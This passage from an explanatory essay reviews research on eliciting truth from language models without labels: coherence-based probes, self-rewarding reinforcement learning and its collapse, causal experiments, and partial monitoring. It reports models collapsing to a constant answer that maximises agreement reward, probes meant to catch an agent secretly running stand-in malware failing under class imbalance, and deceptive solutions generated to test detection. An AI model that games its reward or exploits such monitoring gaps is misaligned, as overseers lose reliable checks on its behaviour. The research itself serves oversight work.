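The reference labels for choosing replies each came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. Noise in the individual judgements may explain why the unsupervised labels did better. People were only about 60% accurate on blog posts, so the method drew out an ability that human labellers could not have taught.

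The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They removed the correct labels from the data file and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model. They had no access to Llama's training text, so they couldn't rule out that it included some of the test material.

Two further checks suggest that the method recovers a concept the model has already learned. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, so the search doesn't simply extend whatever labelling it starts with. Labels from the search also gave better results than equally accurate labels with errors placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the errors from the search fit the model's understanding of the task. An observer who relied on coherence would probably find these errors harder to detect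 than random ones.

They also used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies and train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic model gave the scores, and models from the same company tend to share errors.

The method did no better than chance on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Labels that followed the sun rule might well have predicted each other, but so would labels based on rhyme or imagery, and nothing in the data or the model's training favoured the sun rule. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can only draw out concepts that are *salient*,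 or prominent, in the pretrained model.

### Harder tests

Most tests of these methods have used data in which truth is prominent, the two labels are about equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) removed these advantages one at a time and tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and bootstrapping. Bootstrapping is related to internal coherence maximisation but needs less compute. It repeatedly prompts the model with its own previous answers as examples.

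They also tested *easy-to-hard training*, which trains a probe on correct labels for an easy task in the hope that it will also work on a harder one. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

In the first experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues attached a distracting cue to one solution at random. One cue, a statement that a professor had reached that solution's answer, tested for *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with people. With this cue, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and the clustering repair didn't noticeably help. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a change of tense.

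Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it was more salient. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so the explanation partly restates the result.

Another test used prompts about whether political statements were factually correct. For nearly every method, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of many probes. When the prompts were about political leaning instead, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. This suggests that many of the probes found the same property whichever question was in the prompt.

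The second challenge was a shortage of one kind of example. Someone looking for harmful computer commands, for instance, may have many commands, nearly all of them safe. Each example in this experiment was a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent that was either doing an ordinary task or secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware.

Canavan and colleagues measured performance by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a random malicious sequence than to a random safe one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two malicious sequences score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The malicious sequence scores higher in five of the six possible malicious-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

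With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no method passed an AUROC of 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, which reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. It didn't train on the command sequences, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. If one malicious sequence were hidden among 1,000 safe ones, about 250 safe sequences would rank above it on average at an AUROC of 0.75, and about 130 at 0.87.

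Subtracting averages helps to explain why imbalance can harm the probes. If every training sequence is safe, "Suspicious? Yes" is always false and "Suspicious? No" is always true, so removing the average difference between "Yes" and "No" also removes the average difference between false and true. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes on maths solutions that were all correct, performance fell as expected, but when the solutions were all wrong, contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis did at least as well as with a balanced set.

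The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. Ideally, a method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths. This share would be 50% if the two groups had identical scores, and nearly 100% if only the maths scores varied. Every method without labels for the mixed task stayed below 60%, including some whose AUROC on the maths was above 0.8. Bootstrapping, for example, gave confident scores to opinions. But the share also falls if a method gives the two groups different average scores, as contrast-consistent search did, so a low figure doesn't always mean overconfidence.

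Combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, or combining many probes, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Stronger methods might do better, since the experiments did not include fine-tuning, which had produced Wen and colleagues' best results, and did not let the models reason step by step before answering.

The unsupervised probes also had help from labels. Canavan and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true", choosing whichever gave the higher AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 would have counted as 0.7. They also took activations from the layer where contrast-consistent search had worked best on the original maths problems, which they could only know from labels. Someone using these methods to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice would have no such labels, and might not discover that the method had failed.

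### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why coherence can nevertheless improve accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one at a time and predicting each from those before it. With the sign reversed, this is the *description length*, the number of bits needed to record the answers in a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable answers. (Wen and colleagues' score is closely related but predicts each answer from all the others.)

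Qiu and colleagues give an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody has it on only one. Everyone else has mustard or some other sauce on burgers, and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for either food alone, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a description length of 1.7 bits compared with 2.5 for any other. Choosing the answers together can therefore give a different answer to every question than choosing each one separately.

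On this account, the most coherent answers are more likely to be true if the model's probabilities already reflect the truth. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, has already supplied the supervision these methods seem to lack. The pretrained model acts as a prior over sets of answers, much as knowledge of English did for the codebreaker.

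Their main theorem concerns a learner that has N correctly labelled examples as well as unlabelled ones. The learner chooses the set of answers that maximises

accuracy on the labelled examples − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where L is the description length of the answers and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Subtracting a penalty for long descriptions discourages the learner from simply memorising the labels. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 1%, the penalty is 10 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, and 32 points for one that takes 1,000. As N shrinks to zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the guarantee depends on having labels.

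The theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy. The bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to this distribution, so using it as the prior gives the best guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average description length, so it applies only when δ, the probability that the guarantee fails, is extremely small. If the average is 100 bits, log₂(1/δ) might have to be about 1,000, which makes δ about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest penalty in the bound is √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N), and keeping that to 10 percentage points would take about 200,000 labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They also note that the method with the highest lower bound may not be the most accurate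 in practice, and that they haven't compared it directly with other ways of penalising complexity.

The methods that the theory is meant to explain use no labelled examples when they run. For these methods, Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that maximising coherence alone, with a prior that has already learned from labelled examples, is equivalent to the learner's calculation above when there are many examples and the right number of unlabelled questions. Their argument relies on two unproved approximations, one of which is that training loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors.

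Some of their experiments fit the theory. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems and "incorrect but convincing" ones. When a very small language model scored the solutions directly, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. But related honest solutions made each other more predictable than related deceptive ones did, so a score based on coherence separated the two better.

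The experiment doesn't establish Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that making many related answers plausible together is equivalent to telling the truth. The deceptive solutions came from a simple instruction to deceive, and solutions built on the same mistake might make each other just as predictable as honest solutions do.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly replaced a small model's answers to 100 maths questions with new ones it generated using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Runs peaked at 46% on average, about halfway through, and then got worse. They recommend stopping when a desirable property such as accuracy begins to decline, but an observer needs labels or some other measure of accuracy to see when that happens.

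### Whether "without labels" means "without a signal"

Verification signals don't need labels, and pretraining text contains a vast number of them, including worked solutions, corrections of common mistakes and ordinary uses of the word "true". Internal coherence maximisation therefore works without labels for the task, but it relies on signals the model received during pretraining.

This explains why the method could recover a concept such as mathematical correctness but not a private preference for poems about the sun. It also suggests the method will struggle when the pretraining text fits two concepts equally well. Qiu and colleagues say that coherent falsehoods will usually conflict with that text or with later observations, but they leave open whether these conflicts are enough to determine a unique answer. Their theorem doesn't settle this, because it measures accuracy against whatever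 distribution generated the data. If that distribution is human writing, a model could score perfectly by reproducing people's answers, including their mistakes.

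## Training a model on its own agreement or confidence

Internal coherence maximisation uses a language model's judgement to label a fixed set of examples. Developers can also use that judgement in training, by rewarding the model when its answers agree with each other or when it is confident in them. This reward depends only on the model's output, so a false answer receives the same reward as a true one given with the same consistency or confidence.

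These methods are forms of *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For maths questions, developers usually reward answers that match an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which uses the model's own most common answer in place of the key. The model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers.

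### One update

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and five of the answers are A. Those five earn 1 and the other three earn 0. A common training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation*, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average here is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each A has an advantage of 0.77 and each other answer has an advantage of −1.29. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. If A is wrong and one of the other three answers is right, the advantages are the same, and the update makes the right answer less likely.

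If all eight samples agree, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update, whether the shared answer is true or false. This can happen before the model is certain, since a model that gives A 99% of the time will give it in all eight samples 92% of the time.

Learning from an answer key also stops when all eight answers are wrong, but it can resume when a later sample is right. If one of eight later samples is right and the other seven give the same wrong answer, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 with a key and −2.65 with a vote.

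*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of repeated updates. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Training to completion on one vote would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, three such rounds would raise the probability of A from 62.5% to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. A Bayesian learner's beliefs would change in the same way if each round brought evidence 2.7 times as likely under A as under the other answers, but the model has observed nothing new.

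Each real update moves the model only part of the way towards always giving the majority answer. He et al. argue that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes the model more likely to give it, the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start. They call this *sharpening*.

### When a vote is a good guide

A vote improves on a single answer if the right answer is the most likely one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the accuracy of a majority vote over independent samples. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote over eight samples is right 71% of the time, with ties broken at random, and a vote over 64 is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, these figures fall to 29% and about 5%.

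*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error in this example. At 60%, the vote is wrong only through bad luck in sampling, and more samples make that less likely. At 40%, the model's most likely answer is wrong, so more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the vote if the other votes are spread across different wrong answers.

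Sharpening can therefore raise a test score without changing the model's most likely answer to any question. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on six questions and 30% of the time on four others, where its most likely answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, although it now always gets the last four questions wrong. If training only sharpens answers, the model can never be more accurate than its initial majority votes.

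### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues' models improved on most tests. These are some of their results for single answers, on two sets of competition maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and one of graduate-level questions (GPQA):

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
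| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Some of these gains are too large to be explained by sharpening individual answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the accuracy of the first model's majority votes on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% before training to 85.2% afterwards. After training, its single answers were also more accurate than its majority votes had been before training.

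Training on the votes helped even on AIME 2024, where the winning answer was initially right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit": when the winning answer is wrong, any different wrong answer still correctly earns nothing. They found that 92% of the rewards were correct. But a high share of correct rewards doesn't ensure that training encourages right answers. If two of eight samples share a wrong answer and each of the other six gives a different wrong answer, 75% of the rewards are correct, but the only answer rewarded is wrong.

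Part of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 32.5% of those at the second-hardest level. A model limited by its mathematical ability would be unlikely to do worse on easier questions. Training raised its score on the easiest questions to 71.2% and cut its average response from 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624, so it may simply have learned to state an answer and stop. In their review of such claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu sensibly propose that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt.

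*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence instead of votes as the reward. This reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token are from being equal, averaged over the response. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61, regardless of which token is right.

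Training Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with self-certainty as the reward raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the reward came from either an answer key or a vote. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, self-certainty raised the model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two rewards slightly lowered it. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but it had been producing repetitive text before training, so much of its gain probably came from learning to write a usable response.

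### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training at first kept pace with training on correct answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by majority vote peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The reward for agreement jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

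A model that gives the same answer to everything earns the highest possible reward, because its samples always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 updates, a Qwen2.5-3B model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its samples agreed, so it received full reward.

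Sharpening alone doesn't explain this. The model presumably didn't favour 0 for either question at the start, since its reasoning still led to the right answers. The theorem from He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same, but the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on some can change its answers to others.

He et al. tried to prevent collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base by testing five rewards based on agreement or confidence and varying four training settings. Accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The rewards failed in different ways. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token response scores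 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. Rewards that averaged uncertainty over the tokens encouraged repetition instead, since repeated text is easy to predict.

Over 600 updates, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the samples for each question soon agree, so the advantages fall to zero and the model stops changing before it learns to give the same answer to every question. On a large set, the samples still disagree on some questions, so the model keeps changing.

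They also tried three remedies on larger sets. The first was to stop training early, using correct answers to 1% of the problems to find when accuracy peaked. The second was to use fixed votes from the original model, so that answering 0 to everything would no longer earn a high reward. This made training more stable with similar accuracy. The third was to train on the one-third of problems where the original votes were most nearly unanimous, which delayed the collapse without using labels. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), comparing votes across different wordings of a question gave more stable results, although a model that gave every question the same answer would also pass that test.

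Someone training a model without labels needs to know when to stop. He et al. propose measuring how many updates a model goes through before it collapses, which they found predicts how much it will gain from training with an answer key. They say their measure needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where less than 1% of rewards match those an answer key would give, and checking that requires a key. The sudden jump in agreement that Shafayat et al. observed would be a warning sign that needs no labels.

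### Rewards that carry no information

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the reward contained information about the right answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly poor rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Correct answers | 29.1 |
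| Majority vote | Answers matching the original model's vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Answers matching a vote known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Part of the explanation is that this model often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and it was right in 61% of those and 28% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that increase would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training.

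Random rewards don't favour any answer on average, so Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the training algorithm. The algorithm clips updates, which means it stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore reinforces what the model already tends to do. The model did not reliably improve when trained without clipping.

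*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the cause an open question. One rival explanation is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the answer key changed scores on AIME 2025, a test newer than the models, by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

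Other researchers think clipping has too small an effect and the strength of the original model matters more. Code can't be the full explanation either, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task even though it almost never used code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt can draw out useful behaviour even when the reward carries no information.

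These results weaken the evidence for majority voting, because researchers have often tested it on Qwen models. Zuo and colleagues' 15-point gain for Llama on MATH-500 is harder to dismiss, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random and wrong rewards barely improved a Llama model or made it worse. But Shao and colleagues tried test-time reinforcement learning on several model families and found that it often failed to help models other than Qwen.

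### New knowledge or sharper answers?

He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured, whether right or wrong. This supports the view that such training adds no knowledge. But in another experiment, they trained, again one at a time, on six problems where the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on.

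Wilson and colleagues explain how training can help with one problem while rewarding a wrong answer to another. Each update adds up the effects of many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If 100 wrong labels push the parameters equally hard in unrelated directions, their combined push is about 10 times as strong as one label's, rather than the 100 times it would be if they all pushed in the same direction. Correct labels share a direction, so they can outweigh wrong ones.

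They compared the updates from votes with those from an answer key in five models. After correcting for noise, the average directions matched within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The comparison left out questions where the samples were all right or all wrong, and the all-wrong questions matter because a vote on them can only reward errors. Small differences may also add up over many updates, and the model trained with the key still ended with more accurate majority votes on new problems.

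A model trained on its own agreement or confidence depends only on the original model, the questions and chance. If these were the same but the true answers were different, training would give the same result, so it can't provide new evidence about which answers are true. It can still help a model apply what it already knows to questions it used to get wrong. Similarly, a codebreaker may need hours to find a key even though the ciphertext already determines it.

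Training a model on its own agreement or confidence works only if its errors aren't biased in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that the direction of the update stayed the same when they reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, but the update lost that direction when they reversed the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones. They expect voting to fail in the same way on widely held misconceptions.

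## What an agent can learn by acting

An agent can produce new evidence by acting and observing the result, whereas a model trained on its own answers gets none. Intervening can distinguish two hypotheses that make the same predictions for a learner who only watches, so whether they are observationally equivalent depends on what the learner can do as well as what it can see.

### Setting a variable by hand

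Suppose two measurements, X and Y, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. X may cause Y, with Y equal to 0.6X plus independent noise of variance 0.64, or Y may cause X, with X equal to 0.6Y plus noise of the same kind. Both accounts imply the same joint distribution, so no number of recorded pairs can distinguish them. For example, among the cases where X happens to be 2, Y averages 1.2 under either account.

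A researcher can distinguish the accounts by setting X to 2 by hand. If X causes Y, Y will average 1.2. If Y causes X, setting X only overrides Y's influence on it, so Y will still average 0. About 25 trials would measure Y's average to within roughly 0.2, which is easily enough to tell 1.2 from 0.

An average of 0 would also fit a third account, in which a hidden variable causes both X and Y. The researcher can test this by setting Y, which will change X if Y causes X but not if a hidden variable causes both.

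Researchers usually choose the value of X at random, an idea that goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s. If doctors decided who received a drug, they might give it to the sickest patients, which would make it look harmful. A coin toss keeps the patients' health, and everything else, from influencing who gets the drug.

### Markov equivalence

Suppose people who exercise more tend to be in a better mood, but this correlation disappears among people who sleep equally well. Exercise might improve sleep, which improves mood. Mood might improve sleep, which leads people to exercise. Or sleep might affect both of the others. These accounts are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same pattern of dependence and independence among the variables. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, points out that a single experiment on the middle variable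 separates all three:

| Account | Does changing sleep affect exercise? | Does it affect mood? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise → sleep → mood | No | Yes |
| Mood → sleep → exercise | Yes | No |
| Exercise ← sleep → mood | Yes | Yes |

An agent can distinguish a fourth account, in which exercise and mood each affect sleep, from the other three without an experiment. This account predicts that exercise and mood are unrelated overall but related among people who sleep equally well. If someone sleeps well without exercising, for instance, a good mood is a likely explanation.

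There are 25 ways to connect three variables by causal arrows without forming a loop, and they fall into 11 Markov equivalence classes. Only four of the 25 are alone in their class. The largest class contains the six structures in which every pair of variables has a direct link, so if all three variables are linked, the pattern of dependence gives no information about the direction of any arrow. (As with two variables, linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise can reveal the directions without an experiment.)

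### How many experiments are enough

*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) proves that N − 1 experiments are enough for any N above 2 if each experiment randomises one variable. Randomising a variable shows which of the variables linked to it are its effects, and the rest of those linked variables must be its causes. The same data show which of the other variables have direct links to each other. The last variable needs no experiment of its own, because the researcher has already randomised the variable at the other end of each of its links.

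In the worst case, fewer experiments are not enough. If a researcher never randomises either of two linked variables, and both affect all the others, the researcher can't tell which of the two causes the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case.

A more obvious method is to test each pair of variables while holding all the others fixed, and to repeat the test for every combination of fixed values. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, that could take 295,245 experiments instead of nine.

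Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, allowed each experiment to randomise any number of variables independently. The number of experiments needed for N variables then falls to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, which is ten for 1,000 variables. Numbering the variables in binary shows why so few are enough. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. If the other responds, the randomised variable causes it. If it doesn't, either it causes the randomised variable or the two have no direct link, and a final round of passive observation can settle which.

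These results assume that the researcher can randomise every variable and has enough data to detect every dependence. They also assume that there are no causal loops, that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, and that influences never cancel out exactly. This last assumption is called *faithfulness*.

Hidden causes make the task much harder. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether exercise affects mood directly as well as through sleep, while one hidden variable affects exercise and mood and another affects sleep and mood. Eberhardt shows that in a case like this, experiments on one variable at a time may not settle the question, whatever statistical method the researcher uses. Randomising both exercise and sleep in the same experiment can settle it. In general, with hidden causes and no further assumptions, at least one experiment may have to randomise every measured variable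 but one, which is often impractical or unethical.

A stronger assumption, that all the effects are linear, can replace those experiments. Suppose separate experiments give a correlation of 0.5 between exercise and sleep and 0.4 between sleep and mood. The route through sleep then accounts for a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 between exercise and mood. If randomising exercise gives a correlation of 0.35 between exercise and mood, the remaining 0.15 is the direct effect of exercise on mood.

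Some pairs of hypotheses predict the same results for every experiment on the measured variables. A simple example involves a switch, a lamp and a hidden fair coin that someone tosses before each trial. In one account, the lamp matches the switch if the coin lands heads and does the opposite if it lands tails. In the other, the switch does nothing, and the lamp comes on if the coin lands heads. Both accounts predict that the lamp will be on half the time, whatever anyone does to the switch. Faithfulness would rule out the first account, but it is itself an assumption. Eberhardt gives a more complicated example with three measured variables and concludes that experiments can't be a gold standard for discovering causes independently of such assumptions.

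### Acting without seeing the result

An agent may have to act without ever finding out how well its actions worked. *Partial monitoring* is a mathematical framework for this situation. In each round, the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. One table gives the agent's loss for every combination of action and outcome, and another gives the feedback it receives. The agent knows both tables in advance, but in each round it sees only the feedback.

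Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a simplified spam filter as an example. Assume that nothing in an email's text helps the filter classify it. The filter can guess, or it can pay a cost c to find out:

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "spam" | 0 | 1 | None |
| Guess "not spam" | 1 | 0 | None |
| Ask | c | c | Whether it was spam |

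The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the agent's total loss minus the total loss from always taking the action that was best in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the agent's average loss approaches that of the best fixed action.

Suppose first that the filter can't ask. In one possible world every email is spam, and in another none is. The filter gets the same feedback in both, whatever it does, so its actions give it no evidence about which world it is in. It must therefore mark the same number of emails as spam on average in both worlds, say m out of T. In the all-spam world, always guessing "spam" would make no mistakes, so the filter's expected regret is T − m. In the no-spam world it is m. These add up to T, so in at least one world the expected regret is at least T/2. Over a million emails, that is at least 500,000 mistakes on average, which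 is no better than tossing a coin.

### Paying to find out

The filter can now also ask whether an email is spam, for a loss of 1, the same as for a mistake. Apart from what the filter learns, asking is never the best action, because a guess loses only about 0.5 on average even when spam and other emails are equally common. The filter must therefore weigh the loss from asking against the loss from guessing wrongly.

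Suppose the share of spam is slightly above or slightly below one half, and the difference between the two possibilities is Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² questions, as with the nearly fair coins. Each question costs about 0.5 more than a guess. A filter that asks far fewer questions will remain unsure, and in at least one of the two worlds it will make the worse guess on a large share of the emails. Each worse guess adds Δ to its expected loss, so over T emails the loss is up to ΔT. The hardest case is the one where both options cost about the same:

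1/Δ² = ΔT, so Δ = T^(−1/3)

The number of questions and the number of extra mistakes are then both proportional to T^(2/3). With a million emails, the hardest Δ is 1 percentage point, and the filter must either ask roughly 10,000 questions or risk a similar number of extra mistakes. With a billion emails, the hardest Δ is ten times smaller, so the filter needs 100 times as many questions. If emails arrive at random, a filter can match this rate by asking about the first T^(2/3) emails and then always guessing whichever kind was more common.

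*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) uses two nearly balanced worlds of this kind to prove that no method can do better in such games.

Lowering the loss for asking to 0.5 changes the rate, and regret then grows roughly like √T. When the two kinds of email are almost equally common, asking loses only Δ/2 more than guessing, so 1/Δ² questions add about 1/(2Δ) in total. If Δ is larger than 1/√T, this total is less than √T. If Δ is smaller, even guessing wrongly every time adds less than √T. If asking carries no loss, the filter can ask every time and have no regret.

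### Four rates of learning

Bartók and colleagues showed that with finitely many actions and outcomes, and outcomes drawn at random from a fixed distribution, every game falls into one of four classes:

| Class | Regret grows like | Increase if T rises 1,000-fold | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Zero | None | Asking is free |
| Easy | √T | About 32 times | Asking costs up to 0.5 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 100 times | Asking costs more than 0.5 |
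| Hopeless | T | 1,000 times | Asking is impossible |

These rates are for the best possible method in the worst case, and the rate for easy games ignores logarithmic factors. No game has an intermediate rate such as T^0.6. Bartók and colleagues also covered most games in which an adversary chooses the outcomes, but left out those with an action that is best only at an exact tie, such as asking when it carries a loss of exactly 0.5. Lattimore and Szepesvári covered the remaining games and corrected errors in earlier proofs.

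The class depends on whether the agent can estimate the difference in loss between actions. A game is *globally observable*, and so not hopeless, if the agent can do this for every pair of actions that might be best, using feedback from any of its actions. Two actions are neighbours if they can tie for best. A game is *locally observable*, and therefore easy or trivial, if the agent can compare any two neighbours using only actions that are also best when those two tie. The spam filter can always compare its two guesses by asking, so its game is globally observable. The guesses tie when spam and other emails are equally common. Asking is then at least as good as guessing only if its loss is 0.5 or less, so the game is locally observable only in that case.

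The agent doesn't need to estimate the losses themselves to find the best action. For example, if every action incurs the same unseen loss, the agent can never learn its total loss, but it can still learn which action is best.

Pricing is an example of a hard game. A seller names a price and sees only whether the customer buys, not how much more the customer would have paid. To compare charging £1 with charging £3, the seller must know how many customers would pay £2, and can find out only by charging £2. This is costly if £2 is a worse price than both. If only adjacent prices can be nearly tied for best, regret grows only like √T.

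Even detailed feedback can leave a game hopeless. Bartók and colleagues give an example with six outcomes and two actions. Across the outcomes, the first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The feedback is different for each of the first four outcomes but the same for the fifth and sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs 45% of the time. If the fifth occurs the rest of the time, the first action is better, with an average loss of 3.2 against 3.8. If the sixth occurs instead, the second action is better, with an average loss of 3.25 against 3.75. The agent gets the same feedback in both cases, so it can never learn which action to take.

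The framework also assumes that the agent knows what its feedback means. If the filter's questions might get false answers, the feedback table is itself a hypothesis, and asking more questions won't necessarily show whether the table is right.

### Do all theories have equivalent rivals?

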